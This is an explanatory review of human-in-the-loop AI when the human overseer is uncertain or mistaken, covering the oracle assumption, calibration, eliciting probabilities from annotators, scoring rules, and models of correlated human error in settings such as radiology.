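# Human-in-the-Loop AI When the Human Is Uncertain: Open Challenges for Oversight of Safety-Critical Systems

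## The assumption that the human is always right

Human-in-the-loop AI systems depend on a person for labels, corrections, approvals or decisions. Developers often use them where a mistake could injure someone, as in medical diagnosis, because they do not trust the software to act alone and want a person to catch its errors. Yet much of the research behind these systems assumes that this person is never wrong or uncertain.

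### What the person does

One job of the human overseer is to correct a prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes software that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. The software is a concept-based model, which first predicts features that a person can read and then predicts the grade from those features alone. From an x-ray x, it predicts ten clinical signs ĉ = g(x), such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then computes the grade ŷ = f(ĉ). A radiologist who sees a bone spur that the software missed can overwrite that entry in ĉ, and the software recalculates the grade. Researchers call this replacement an intervention, and a mistaken one can make that patient's grade wrong.

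People also supply feedback for training. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program attempting a simulated task and asked which clip was better. The program learned what to aim for from those choices. Chatbot developers have since adopted the method, asking raters to compare written answers. Mistakes have wider effects here, because a model trained on bad feedback applies what it learned to cases that no rater saw.

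In a third arrangement, called learning to defer, developers train a system both to predict and to pick out the cases that a person should decide instead. The person's answer on those cases becomes the system's answer, and nothing checks it afterward.

### The oracle assumption

In this literature, an oracle is a source that returns the right answer whenever the software queries it. The oracle assumption is that the human in the loop is such a source, always correct and always certain. In *Proactive learning*, Donmez and Carbonell (2008) had already found this assumption in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label. They broke it into four parts: the labeller is never wrong, always answers, is the only labeller, and costs either nothing or the same amount for each label.

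Koh and colleagues tested their interventions by having the computer look up the true value of a feature and insert it, rather than by recruiting radiologists. Two such corrections cut the typical error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. They called their results on a second task, naming bird species from photographs, "optimistic", partly because they had assumed that experts never misidentify a feature. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still simulates the person by inserting true values, and presents the resulting rise in accuracy as evidence that the models respond well to correction, without this caveat. In *Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop*, Katt and Kaski (2026) see the same assumption in fine-tuning language models from human feedback.

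Designers have decent reasons for it. The mathematics is far simpler. For a system that hands over some of its cases, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a standard expression for the error rate, which in words is

$$P(\text{model decides and is wrong}) + P(\text{person decides and is wrong}).$$

Treating the person as an oracle who is always right sets the term for their errors to zero, so the designer doesn't need to model how people err. It also makes the problem trivial, because the best policy is to hand every case to the person unless there is a penalty for using their time. Pugnana and colleagues point out that when the person can be wrong, handing over every case may not be the best policy even without such a penalty.

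Simulated humans also make experiments faster and easier to control. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, which added up to between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per experiment. Their "synthetic oracle", a script that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, replied at once. Researchers repeat each experiment many times to average out luck in training, and *CueLearner* (2025), on teaching robots from relative feedback, describes human annotators as impractical for that many runs, though it did use human feedback to train one real navigation policy at the end. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) lists the lack of real human annotations among its limitations, but defends synthetic experts on the ground that researchers can set their cost, specialism and consistency.

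A simulated expert need not be perfect. In one experiment, Pugnana and colleagues simulated people who were right 100%, 80% and 60% of the time. This is a clear improvement on the oracle, but a fixed error rate is still unrealistic for a doctor because real mistakes are concentrated in difficult cases.

The assumption distorts results more in some tasks than in others. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a scripted teacher with human teachers on seven datasets of simulated robot movement. With human teachers, the average score fell only from 78.6 to 75.5, although it dropped from 108.1 to 90.8 on one walking task and rose slightly on a hopping task. Choosing the better of two short clips is easy, so we shouldn't assume the gap would be as small in a clinic.

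Correcting a model's features seems harder. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 705 participants, who classified either emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or photographs of sparrows as one of two species. Some participants could edit the features that the model detected. An oracle would change every wrong feature and leave the others alone, but these participants changed 22% of the email features and 33% of the photograph features that disagreed with the reference annotations. They also changed 9% and 5%, respectively, of the features that were already right. About a third of them never edited anything.

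Models usually get most features right, so people can introduce more errors than they fix even if they change a smaller share of the right features than of the wrong ones. If a model detected 90% of features correctly, then at the rates from the bird study, people would correct 33 of the 100 wrong features in every 1,000 and spoil 45 of the 900 right ones. This estimate probably overstates the harm, since participants may have changed some features only to see how the prediction changed. They classified birds more accurately when they intervened than when they did not (88% against 79%). On the emails, where a feature such as "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion, intervening made no significant difference to accuracy.

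### Wrong, unsure and miscalibrated

Error, uncertainty and miscalibration are different things. A radiologist is wrong if she reports a clear lung when the patient has a tumour, however confident she is. She is uncertain if she puts the chance of a tumour at 40%, whether or not the patient has one. She is miscalibrated if her stated confidence does not match how often she is right, which can be seen only over many cases. If she is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims she makes with 80% confidence are true.

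Researchers often measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort a person's answers into groups b by stated confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and weight it by the group's share of all N answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans. On 60 of them she is 95% sure but right on only 48, or 80%, a gap of 15 percentage points. On the other 40 she is 60% sure and right on 24, or 60%, so there is no gap. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points, all of it from the scans where she felt confident. A system could treat her stated confidence as accurate only on the scans where she was hesitant.

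A person can be well calibrated without being useful. If 5% of the patients sent for a scan have a tumour, a doctor who says "5%" for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which patients have one.

Uncertainty is usually divided into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give even odds on both, but a dictionary settles only the question about the word. In the clinic, a junior doctor who cannot tell whether a shadow is a rare infection has epistemic uncertainty, which a specialist may resolve in a minute. But when a lesion lies behind the heart on a frontal chest x-ray,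 the image does not show it, so a specialist looking at the same image can tell no more than the junior doctor.

Aleatoric uncertainty is usually described as irreducible, but that word can be misleading. A second expert looking at the same x-ray couldn't see a hidden lesion, but a scan from the side might reveal it immediately. Hüllermeier and Waegeman recognize that a new kind of measurement can resolve uncertainty that no amount of the old kind would. It is therefore useful for designers to ask whether a better-informed person or a different test would help.

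*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further and argues that machine-learning researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. It proposes starting from the decision and measuring uncertainty as the loss a person expects even after choosing the best action given her current beliefs. For example, a doctor might put the chance of a lesion at 30%, and count a missed lesion as a loss of 10 units and a needless follow-up scan as a loss of 1. Sending the patient home has an expected loss of 3 and ordering the scan has an expected loss of 0.7, so she orders the scan and her uncertainty is 0.7. If a missed lesion were a loss of only 1, she would send the patient home and her uncertainty would be 0.3, though her belief about the lesion would be unchanged. The epistemic and aleatoric labels are still useful for asking where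 a doubt comes from, but they don't measure how much it matters.

Errors also differ in whether they cancel out when several people's judgments are combined. Random errors vary from one reading to the next, as when a tired reader misses a nodule she would have caught yesterday. If three readers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Systematic errors go in the same direction each time. If three readers all learned to dismiss the same faint shadow, a vote won't correct the mistake, and neither will adding more readers with the same training.

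Expert ratings of AI output can be skewed in this way. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI-written replies to invented mental-health messages. They agreed poorly, and least on suicide and self-harm. Their scores differed in a consistent direction, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent clinical philosophy, so some of these differences may not be errors. Averaging the scores does not remove a consistent skew of this kind.

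### A thousand scans

An example with invented figures shows how the oracle assumption can reduce accuracy. A hospital has 1,000 scans, 800 easy and 200 hard. On the easy scans, the model is right 96% of the time and the doctor 88%. On the hard scans, the model is right 66% of the time and the doctor 73%.

| Who decides | Easy scans right (of 800) | Hard scans right (of 200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
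| Model alone | 768 | 132 | 900 (90%) |
| Doctor alone | 704 | 146 | 850 (85%) |
| Model on easy scans, doctor on hard | 768 | 146 | 914 (91.4%) |
| Model on easy scans, oracle on hard | 768 | 200 | 968 (96.8%) |

If the doctor reviews every case and overrides the model whenever she disagrees, the final answer is always hers, so the system's accuracy is the same as her own, 85%. A hospital that added this safeguard to a model working alone would increase its errors from 100 to 150.

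Restricting her to the hard scans helps by 1.4 percentage points, but a developer who had tested the same hand-over rule with a simulated oracle would have forecast a gain of 6.8 points. The gain also depends on knowing which scans are hard. If the software handed over 200 scans at random, about 160 would be easy, and the expected total would fall to 890, which is worse than leaving the doctor out. The calculation also rests on two favorable assumptions, that the model's answers do not sway the doctor and that she reads just as well when she sees only hard scans.

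### Three open challenges

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) addresses the oracle assumption that the human is always right. Katherine Collins said in *How sure is sure?*, from Cambridge's Department of Engineering, that "a lot of developers are working to address model uncertainty" but that fewer were working on human uncertainty. The team let people attach probabilities to their interventions and found that existing concept-based models handled these uncertain interventions poorly. They drew three open challenges from these findings.

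The first challenge is that people and models may be uncertain about the same cases. Querying a person helps only if she knows something the model does not. If the doctor had scored 60% on the hard scans instead of 73%, handing them over would have given the hospital 888 right answers, 12 fewer than the model gets alone. Collins and colleagues add that on some cases, such as when a feature is hidden from view, even an expert is not an oracle. A system therefore has to determine whether to query a person and whether to rely on the answer.

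People vary widely in calibration, or how well their stated confidence tracks their accuracy, so "90% sure" from one doctor may deserve more weight than the same words from another. Collins and colleagues would still ask people how confident they are. Forcing someone to sound certain about something she cannot see may well be worse than recording a poorly calibrated estimate. They suggest that software could learn to adjust a person's stated probabilities from a few past answers, and that training might improve the person's own calibration.

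The remaining challenge is that people take substantially longer to give probabilities than to tick a box, and training sets are large. Collins and colleagues call for quicker ways of eliciting uncertainty and for better simulators of it. Oracles are also simulated humans, but a simulator that reproduced human doubt and error would save annotators' time without assuming that the human is always right.

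Since 2023, the question has expanded to include language models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The question now also covers agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own and may need to consult a person who does not know the answer either.

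## Asking people how sure they are

A system can account for a person's doubt only if she has a way to express it. Elicitation is the process of recording her beliefs, and how sure she is of them, in a form software can use. Few researchers do this very precisely. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, found that only 10 modeled the human's uncertainty at all, mostly from coarse traits, self-reports or how heavily people relied on the machine.

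### Words and free text

Ordinary language is the easiest format to use. A radiologist who already writes "probably benign" in her reports spends no extra time on it. But people attach very different numbers to the same word. In studies that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites, people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a split behind such averages, with some people putting "possible" near zero and others near 50%. People agree more about "likely", but in one of the studies that *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pooled, the middle half of the answers still ran from 55% to 85%.

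Assigning each word a fixed number would not solve this, because a word's meaning depends on context. People read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common and, among equally common events, when it is more serious. Individuals are also inconsistent. In *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019), one person's numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" usually did not add up to 100%, and statisticians agreed with one another no better than anyone else did. The study recommends using a number instead of the word, or at least alongside it. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely ?* (2022) cites evidence that giving both helps people reason about probabilities.

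Free text can hold more information than a stock phrase. "Can't tell, the tail is behind a branch" gives the reason for the doubt and suggests that another photograph might settle it. The sentence still has to be turned into a number, which a language model could do. Earlier work that *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes found that models interpret probability phrases much as people do. But the models' interpretations also depended far more than people's on prior beliefs about the statement. If a radiologist expressed doubt about a rare disease, the resulting number could therefore reflect the model's own doubt as well as the radiologist's.

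### Coarse scales

CUB is a standard collection of bird photographs, with labels for 28 groups of features such as wing color and beak shape. The people who labeled it marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", which is quick, but a concept-based model needs a number between 0 and 1. If an annotator said a wing was "probably" blue rather than yellow, a developer who takes "probably" to mean 70% enters 0.7 for blue and 0.3 for yellow. Collins and colleagues tried several values and found that the choice sometimes changed the model's accuracy greatly.

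A single confidence mark also doesn't show where the doubt lies. Collins and colleagues describe an annotator who is certain that a beak is not rounded but can't decide whether to call it dagger-like or pointed. Her uncertainty is narrow, perhaps 70% dagger, 30% pointed and 0% for everything else. Someone with broad uncertainty, who thinks the beak could be almost any shape, would also click "probably". If the form lists seven shapes and the developer assumes broad uncertainty, the 30% left over from "dagger" is split evenly among the other six, at 5% each. The rounded beak she ruled out then gets as much weight as the pointed one she seriously considered.

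A middle course is to ask about each option separately and allow "unsure" as an answer. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 people answer yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits that an image might show. If "yes" counts as 1 and "unsure" as a half, a person who answers yes to 4, unsure to 9 and no to the rest has given the 4 a probability of 67% and the 9 a probability of 33%. Her answers show which digits she is unsure between without requiring her to estimate a probability. The developer still has to choose a weight for "unsure", but the choice mattered little here: counting it as 1 instead of a half changed the trained models' accuracy by less than two percentage points. The method requires a separate answer for every option, which is manageable for ten digits but impractical for 200 species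 of bird.

### What probabilities cost

A soft label gives probabilities over the possible answers instead of one definite answer. Researchers can build one by collecting single answers from many people and counting the votes, but this can lose each person's doubt. If every annotator is 51% sure that a picture shows a deer and 49% sure that it shows a horse, they will all vote for the deer.

Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked individuals for the probabilities directly. They showed 248 people a selection from 1,000 small photographs, most chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Each person named the most likely of ten categories and its probability, could do the same for a second category, and ticked any they thought were definitely wrong. This took a median of 32 seconds per image, compared with about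 1.8 seconds for a single label in an earlier dataset of the same photographs. The researchers then trained image classifiers on different parts of these answers and measured how far their predictions were from labels held out from training.

| What each person gives | People per image | Estimated total time per image | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 51 | 92 seconds | 1.293 |
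| Top label with a probability | 6 | 77 seconds | 1.320 |
| Top two labels, no numbers | 6 | 77 seconds | 1.300 |
| Top two with probabilities, plus ruled-out labels | 6 | 192 seconds | 1.281 |

The full procedure needed far fewer people but took about twice as much total time. Collins, Bhatt and Weller conclude that the probabilities add useful information, though the margins of error on all four results overlap, and naming two candidates without any numbers did almost as well. The case for asking for probabilities is strongest when few annotators are available, and a hospital may have only one specialist who can read a given scan. With only one or two annotators per image, models trained on soft labels did substantially better on nearly every measure.

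### UElic and CUB-S

For their work on concept-based models, Collins and colleagues built an interface called UElic. It displays a photograph, one group of features and all the options in that group. The user selects the options she finds plausible and drags a bar for each to show its probability. The annotator judging the ambiguous beak would set "dagger" to 70 and "pointed" to 30, and leave "rounded" unselected.

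The CUB-S dataset contains 4,984 soft annotations from 89 people recruited online, who each annotated all 28 groups of features for two photographs. The models had repeatedly misclassified about half of the photographs, so the sample is harder than the original collection.

Many people's bars added up to more than 100 for a single group of features. For color this may be sensible, because a bird can be both brown and white. It could also be overconfidence, and it is impossible to tell which from the bars alone.

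To measure calibration, Collins and colleagues computed each annotator's expected calibration error, the weighted gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose an annotator gives 90% to 50 findings, of which 40 are right, and 60% to another 50, of which 30 are right. Her error is

$$\tfrac{50}{100}\,|0.8 - 0.9| + \tfrac{50}{100}\,|0.6 - 0.6| = 0.05.$$

By this measure, most of the CUB-S annotators were reasonably well calibrated and a few very poorly. But easy questions make annotators look better calibrated than they are on difficult ones. Hardly any birds are purple, so an annotator who leaves "purple" at 0% is nearly always right. If the annotator above also gave 0% to 900 features that were plainly absent, her calibration error would fall from 0.05 to 0.005, although she would be just as overconfident about the difficult features.

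On average, annotators understated small probabilities and overstated large ones. Collins and colleagues suspect that people saved effort by selecting only a few of the plausible options, which left the rest at zero, and by rounding high probabilities up to 100. The most common answers were 0 and 100, with another peak at 50, probably because the bars started there. An annotator who selected an option and moved on therefore recorded a probability of 50% without necessarily believing it. A bar with no starting value might avoid this, but it would require one more action per option.

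Some of the measured error may be reasonable uncertainty. The reference answers were the original CUB annotations averaged over all birds of the same species, which Collins and colleagues stress are "not definitive ground truth". If the tail is out of view, an annotator is right to spread her probability over several tail shapes, but she scores badly against a label that records what the species usually looks like. Collins and colleagues also found real mistakes when they checked annotations by hand.

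Medicine has a similar difficulty wherever the reference answer is a majority vote. If six in ten experts would diagnose a particular disease on each of 100 scans, the majority label is "disease" every time. A reader who gives a 60% chance of disease on each scan matches the experts exactly but still has a calibration error of 0.40. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows that models have an equivalent problem. When developers tune a model's confidence to majority votes, the model looks well calibrated but understates how much the annotators disagree.

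### Rewarding honest answers

Annotators in CUB-S all received the same bonus, so rounding to 0 or 100 did not reduce their pay. It can if the bonus depends on a scoring rule, a formula that grades a stated probability once the answer is known. A scoring rule is called proper if a person gets her best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes.

The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For someone who believes that a lesion is present with probability 0.7, the expected loss is

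$$0.7\,(1-q)^2 + 0.3\,q^2 = 0.21 + (q - 0.7)^2.$$

The second term is zero only when q = 0.7. She expects to lose 0.21 if she reports her belief truthfully and 0.30 if she rounds up to certainty. Some plausible formulas reward exaggeration instead. If the loss were the distance between q and the outcome, she would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting truthfully and only 0.30 by claiming certainty.

A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but it can't make those beliefs accurate. In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) briefly trained 400 online workers to spot blast cells, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukemia. The workers gave a probability for each image, and a version of the Brier score set their chance of a $5 bonus. They were still badly overconfident. Blast cells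 appeared in 28% of the images they rated at about 0%, and in only 68% of those they rated at 100%. A scoring rule also requires known answers, so a hospital could apply it only to test cases or to patients whose diagnosis later became clear.

### Overconfidence

Psychologists found the same tendency decades before anyone collected soft labels. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* reports that on questions of moderate difficulty, people are typically right on only 75% of the answers to which they give a probability of 0.9. People do worse when they give ranges. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed experiments in which people gave a range that they thought had a 98% chance of containing some quantity. The true value fell outside the range 20% to 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%.

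The form of the question therefore greatly affects how overconfident people appear. Joshua Klayman and colleagues found in 1999 that people showed little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when they gave ranges, and Pavlovic and colleagues cite this contrast as a reason not to ask annotators for numbers. Extra information can also increase overconfidence. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* recounts an experiment by Stuart Oskamp, who gave clinicians more and more detail about a single patient. Their confidence rose substantially, but their accuracy rose only slightly.

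Some groups are excellent at judging how sure they should be. Lichtenstein and colleagues singled out weather forecasters, and Gideon Keren later found that experienced bridge players were excellent at it too. Both groups learn quickly and repeatedly whether they were right. A radiologist may wait months for a biopsy result or never hear about it, so years of practice may not have taught her how much to trust her own confidence.

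Statisticians have developed structured procedures for getting probabilities out of experts. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), Anthony O'Hagan uses small experiments on people attending his courses to explain why these procedures are necessary. In one, he asked for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales were Muslim, and the probability that more than 2 million were. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on both, because the first number anchored them. In another, participants judged how long a taxi journey might take. Their first answer averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a time they were "95% sure" or "almost sure" of beating. These participants seem to have treated "95%" as a vague phrase, much like the words that numbers are supposed to replace.

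How the options are divided also affects people's answers. When O'Hagan offered "fewer than 60" as one category for China's medal count at the next Olympics, participants gave it an average probability of 0.077. When he split it into two categories, the total rose to 0.104. The sample was small, but the result agrees with older and larger experiments. An interface like UElic may have the same problem, since someone has to choose how many colors to list.

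Formal protocols are designed to limit these biases. A facilitator takes several experts through fixed steps. One protocol first tests the experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do better. This process is reasonable for a few important quantities, such as the failure rate of a critical component, but far too slow for thousands of image labels.

### Training, feedback and correction

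Feedback improves calibration, and most of the improvement seems to come from the first round. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people detailed feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 judgments. Almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, found that telling forecasters how well calibrated they had been improved their later forecasts. Even a very short intervention can have some effect. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* describes an experiment in which people who saw the correct answers to five hard questions were less overconfident on the next 30.

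Calibration training may not teach people to recognize when they are likely to be wrong. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The course reduced their overconfidence when giving ranges, but on true-or-false questions, where they were already underconfident, it made them more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident in general, without making them better at monitoring their own judgment. If doctors are already underconfident, such a course could make their stated probabilities less useful.

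Software can instead correct the numbers after people have given them. Epping and colleagues had each worker judge some images whose answers were known, and fitted a curve that converts that worker's stated probability p into a corrected probability f:

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = \alpha\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta.$$

For an overconfident person, α is below 1, which pulls her answers toward 50%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, a stated 80% becomes 67%. β corrects for answers that are consistently too high or too low.

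The correction made individual workers much better calibrated but no more accurate (65.3% before and 65.4% after). When Epping and colleagues averaged many people's answers, however, the correction raised the accuracy of the combined labels from 81.6% to 85.1%, because confident mistakes counted for less. In a second experiment, on an app for labeling medical images where many users were medical students, accuracy rose from 88.3% to 96.7%. Another group on the same app answered only yes or no, and their combined labels were also about 88% accurate, so collecting probabilities was useful only because the software corrected them.

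Six images with known answers per person were enough for most of the gain in the first experiment, so the method needs little data from each person. I would be wary of using the same fitted curves in a clinic, though, because roughly half of the images in these experiments showed blast cells. A correction learned at that rate could badly overstate the risk where the disease is rare.

There is less evidence on interface and feedback design. Epping and colleagues also showed half of their first group how each practice answer affected the chance of a bonus. This made no apparent difference to performance, but they tested the effect on accuracy, not on calibration. Kelly and Mandel note that there is little support for another common suggestion, prompting people to consider alternatives to their best guess.

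### Doubts that resist numbers

A more basic objection is that some professional uncertainty should not be expressed as a number at all. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, describe a doctor whose patient visits often with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. The doctor may be able to put a probability on an infection, but she also has to decide how to interpret the pattern of visits, whether to ask directly when disclosure could put the patient at risk, and what to write in the record. More data would not necessarily settle these questions, because reasonable people can interpret the same situation differently. Delacroix and colleagues call this hermeneutic uncertainty, as distinct from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. They fear that constant use of percentages will weaken professionals' ability to notice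 such questions.

They discuss AI systems that report uncertainty to professionals, but the argument applies equally to a form that asks the professional for a percentage. They propose that the people who do the work should decide together how a system communicates uncertainty. In cases of suspected abuse, doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would agree on what triggers a prompt and how to word it. The prompt might suggest allowing more time for the patient's own account instead of displaying a risk score.

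Collins, Bhatt and Weller respond to worries about biased probabilities by arguing that demanding a single definite answer loses even more information. This seems right for questions of fact, such as whether someone caused an injury deliberately. A doctor who puts the probability at 40% conveys more than one who must tick yes or no.

It does not answer Delacroix and colleagues on the other questions. "Should I record my suspicion?" has no answer that later proves true or false, so nobody could check whether a doctor who answers 40% is well calibrated, and no scoring rule could reward her for honesty. A form could ask for a probability on the cause of the injury and provide a text box for the other questions. The text would be harder to feed into a model, but a colleague reviewing the case could read it.

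## Estimating how often and in what way a person errs

Some questions about a patient eventually get an answer from a biopsy, an operation or the course of the illness. A developer can compare those answers with what the doctor said and build a human error model, a mathematical description of how the doctor's judgments differ from the truth.

### One reader's error table

The simplest error model is a confusion matrix, a table that counts a person's answers against the true state of each case. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans and 10% of the patients have the disease.

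| | She says "yes" | She says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Disease (100 patients) | 80 | 20 |
| No disease (900 patients) | 90 | 810 |

Her sensitivity, the share of diseased patients she catches, is 80%. Her specificity, the share of healthy patients she clears, is 90%. Of the 170 patients she flags, only 80 have the disease, so a "yes" from her means a 47% chance of disease. A "no" is much more reliable, since 810 of the 830 patients she clears are healthy. Her overall accuracy of 89% doesn't show this difference, and it is one point lower than she would score by saying "no" to every patient.

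The 47% applies only where 10% of patients have the disease. In a clinic where half of patients have it, a "yes" from the same reader would mean an 89% chance of disease. A developer should therefore store the reader's error rates and combine them with the local prevalence.

Now suppose that a second reader with the same error rates also says "yes". If the two make their mistakes independently, the chance of disease is

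$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8^2}{0.1 \times 0.8^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.064}{0.073} \approx 88\%.$$

If the second reader always makes the same mistakes as the first, her "yes" adds no information and the figure stays at 47%. Each reader's error table is the same in both situations, so a developer who has only the tables cannot tell which figure to use.

### Error rates without the answers

Often nobody knows the true answers yet. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates anyway, from the pattern of agreement among several people who judged the same cases. The method has four steps:

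1. Guess the true label of every case, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and work out the prevalence and each person's confusion matrix.
3. Use those error rates to recompute the probability of each label, so that reliable people count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies the odds of disease by one factor for each reader j, where π is the estimated prevalence:

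$$\frac{P(\text{disease} \mid \text{answers})}{P(\text{healthy} \mid \text{answers})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \prod_j \frac{P(\text{answer}_j \mid \text{disease})}{P(\text{answer}_j \mid \text{healthy})}.$$

Suppose three readers judge 1,000 scans, half of which show disease. Reader A is right 95% of the time and readers B and C 70% of the time, but the developer doesn't know this. A agrees with the majority on 890 scans, and B and C on 790 each, so the developer first estimates their accuracy as 89%, 79% and 79%. On 55 scans, A says "no" while B and C say "yes", so the majority label is "diseased". Using the estimated error rates, the odds of disease on each of these scans are (0.11/0.89) × (0.79/0.21)² = 1.75, or a 64% chance. Repeating the estimation lowers this percentage.

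| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance of disease when only A says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 54% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Settled | 95% | 70% | 22% |

The procedure takes dozens of rounds to reach the last row, and Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure". Its final answers match A's on every scan, and 950 of them are right, compared with 889 for the majority vote.

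Three readers are enough because their answers give as many independent frequencies as there are unknowns. Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent frequencies, and the seven unknowns are the prevalence and two error rates for each reader. One reader gives only one frequency. If she says "yes" to 17% of patients, she may be the reader in the first table, or she may make no errors and work where 17% of patients are ill. Hanada and Futami (2026) show in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that two readers can be enough if the developer can also split the cases into two groups with different prevalence, which gives six equations in six unknowns.

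They also used the estimated error rates to calibrate a model. On a task of predicting people's income, they simulated annotators who mislabeled some cases, then adjusted the model's probabilities to match the averaged labels. This raised the model's calibration error from 6.6 to 12.3 percentage points. When they first corrected the labels for the estimated error rates, the calibration error fell to 2.4 points.

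These results depend on strong assumptions. Each case must have one true answer. A reader's error rates must be the same on easy and hard cases of the same class, which is rarely true of doctors. The developer must also assume that at least one named reader is better than chance, because the answers would fit equally well with "disease" and "healthy" swapped throughout. Among cases with the same true answer, the readers must err independently.

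### Shared mistakes

The last assumption can distort the estimates most when it is false, because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If B and C in the example had the same training and always gave the same answer, the method would estimate that they were never wrong and that A, the best reader, was right only 68% of the time.

Two radiologists reading the same scans make the same mistakes more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch breast screens, each read by two radiologists who did not see each other's verdicts. Over about two years, 866 cancers were diagnosed, of which the first readers had found 616, or 71%. Equally good second readers who erred independently would have found 71% of the remaining 250, or about 178, but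 the actual second readers found 82. False alarms overlapped even more. The first readers recalled 2,312 women who did not have cancer. Independent second readers with the same false-alarm rate would have recalled about 2,260 others, but the actual second readers recalled only 530.

Some of this overlap is not due to misjudgment. A few of the cancers may have grown after the screen, and others may have been invisible on it. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined earlier screens that two readers had passed as normal, and they needed a separate category for cancers they could not see even with the later pathology report. The Dutch readers also knew whether the technician who took the images would have recalled the woman, which could have swayed both in the same direction.

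The gain from a second reader also depends on who that reader is. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, having eight radiologists read in pairs and discuss disagreements would have raised average sensitivity only from 63.9% to 68.6%. But the two who specialized in breast imaging found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught.

A standard formula converts correlation into a number of independent opinions. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

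$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent people, and however many more join, the figure never exceeds 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this to nine language models acting as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes, and all nine were wrong together on 5% of the items.

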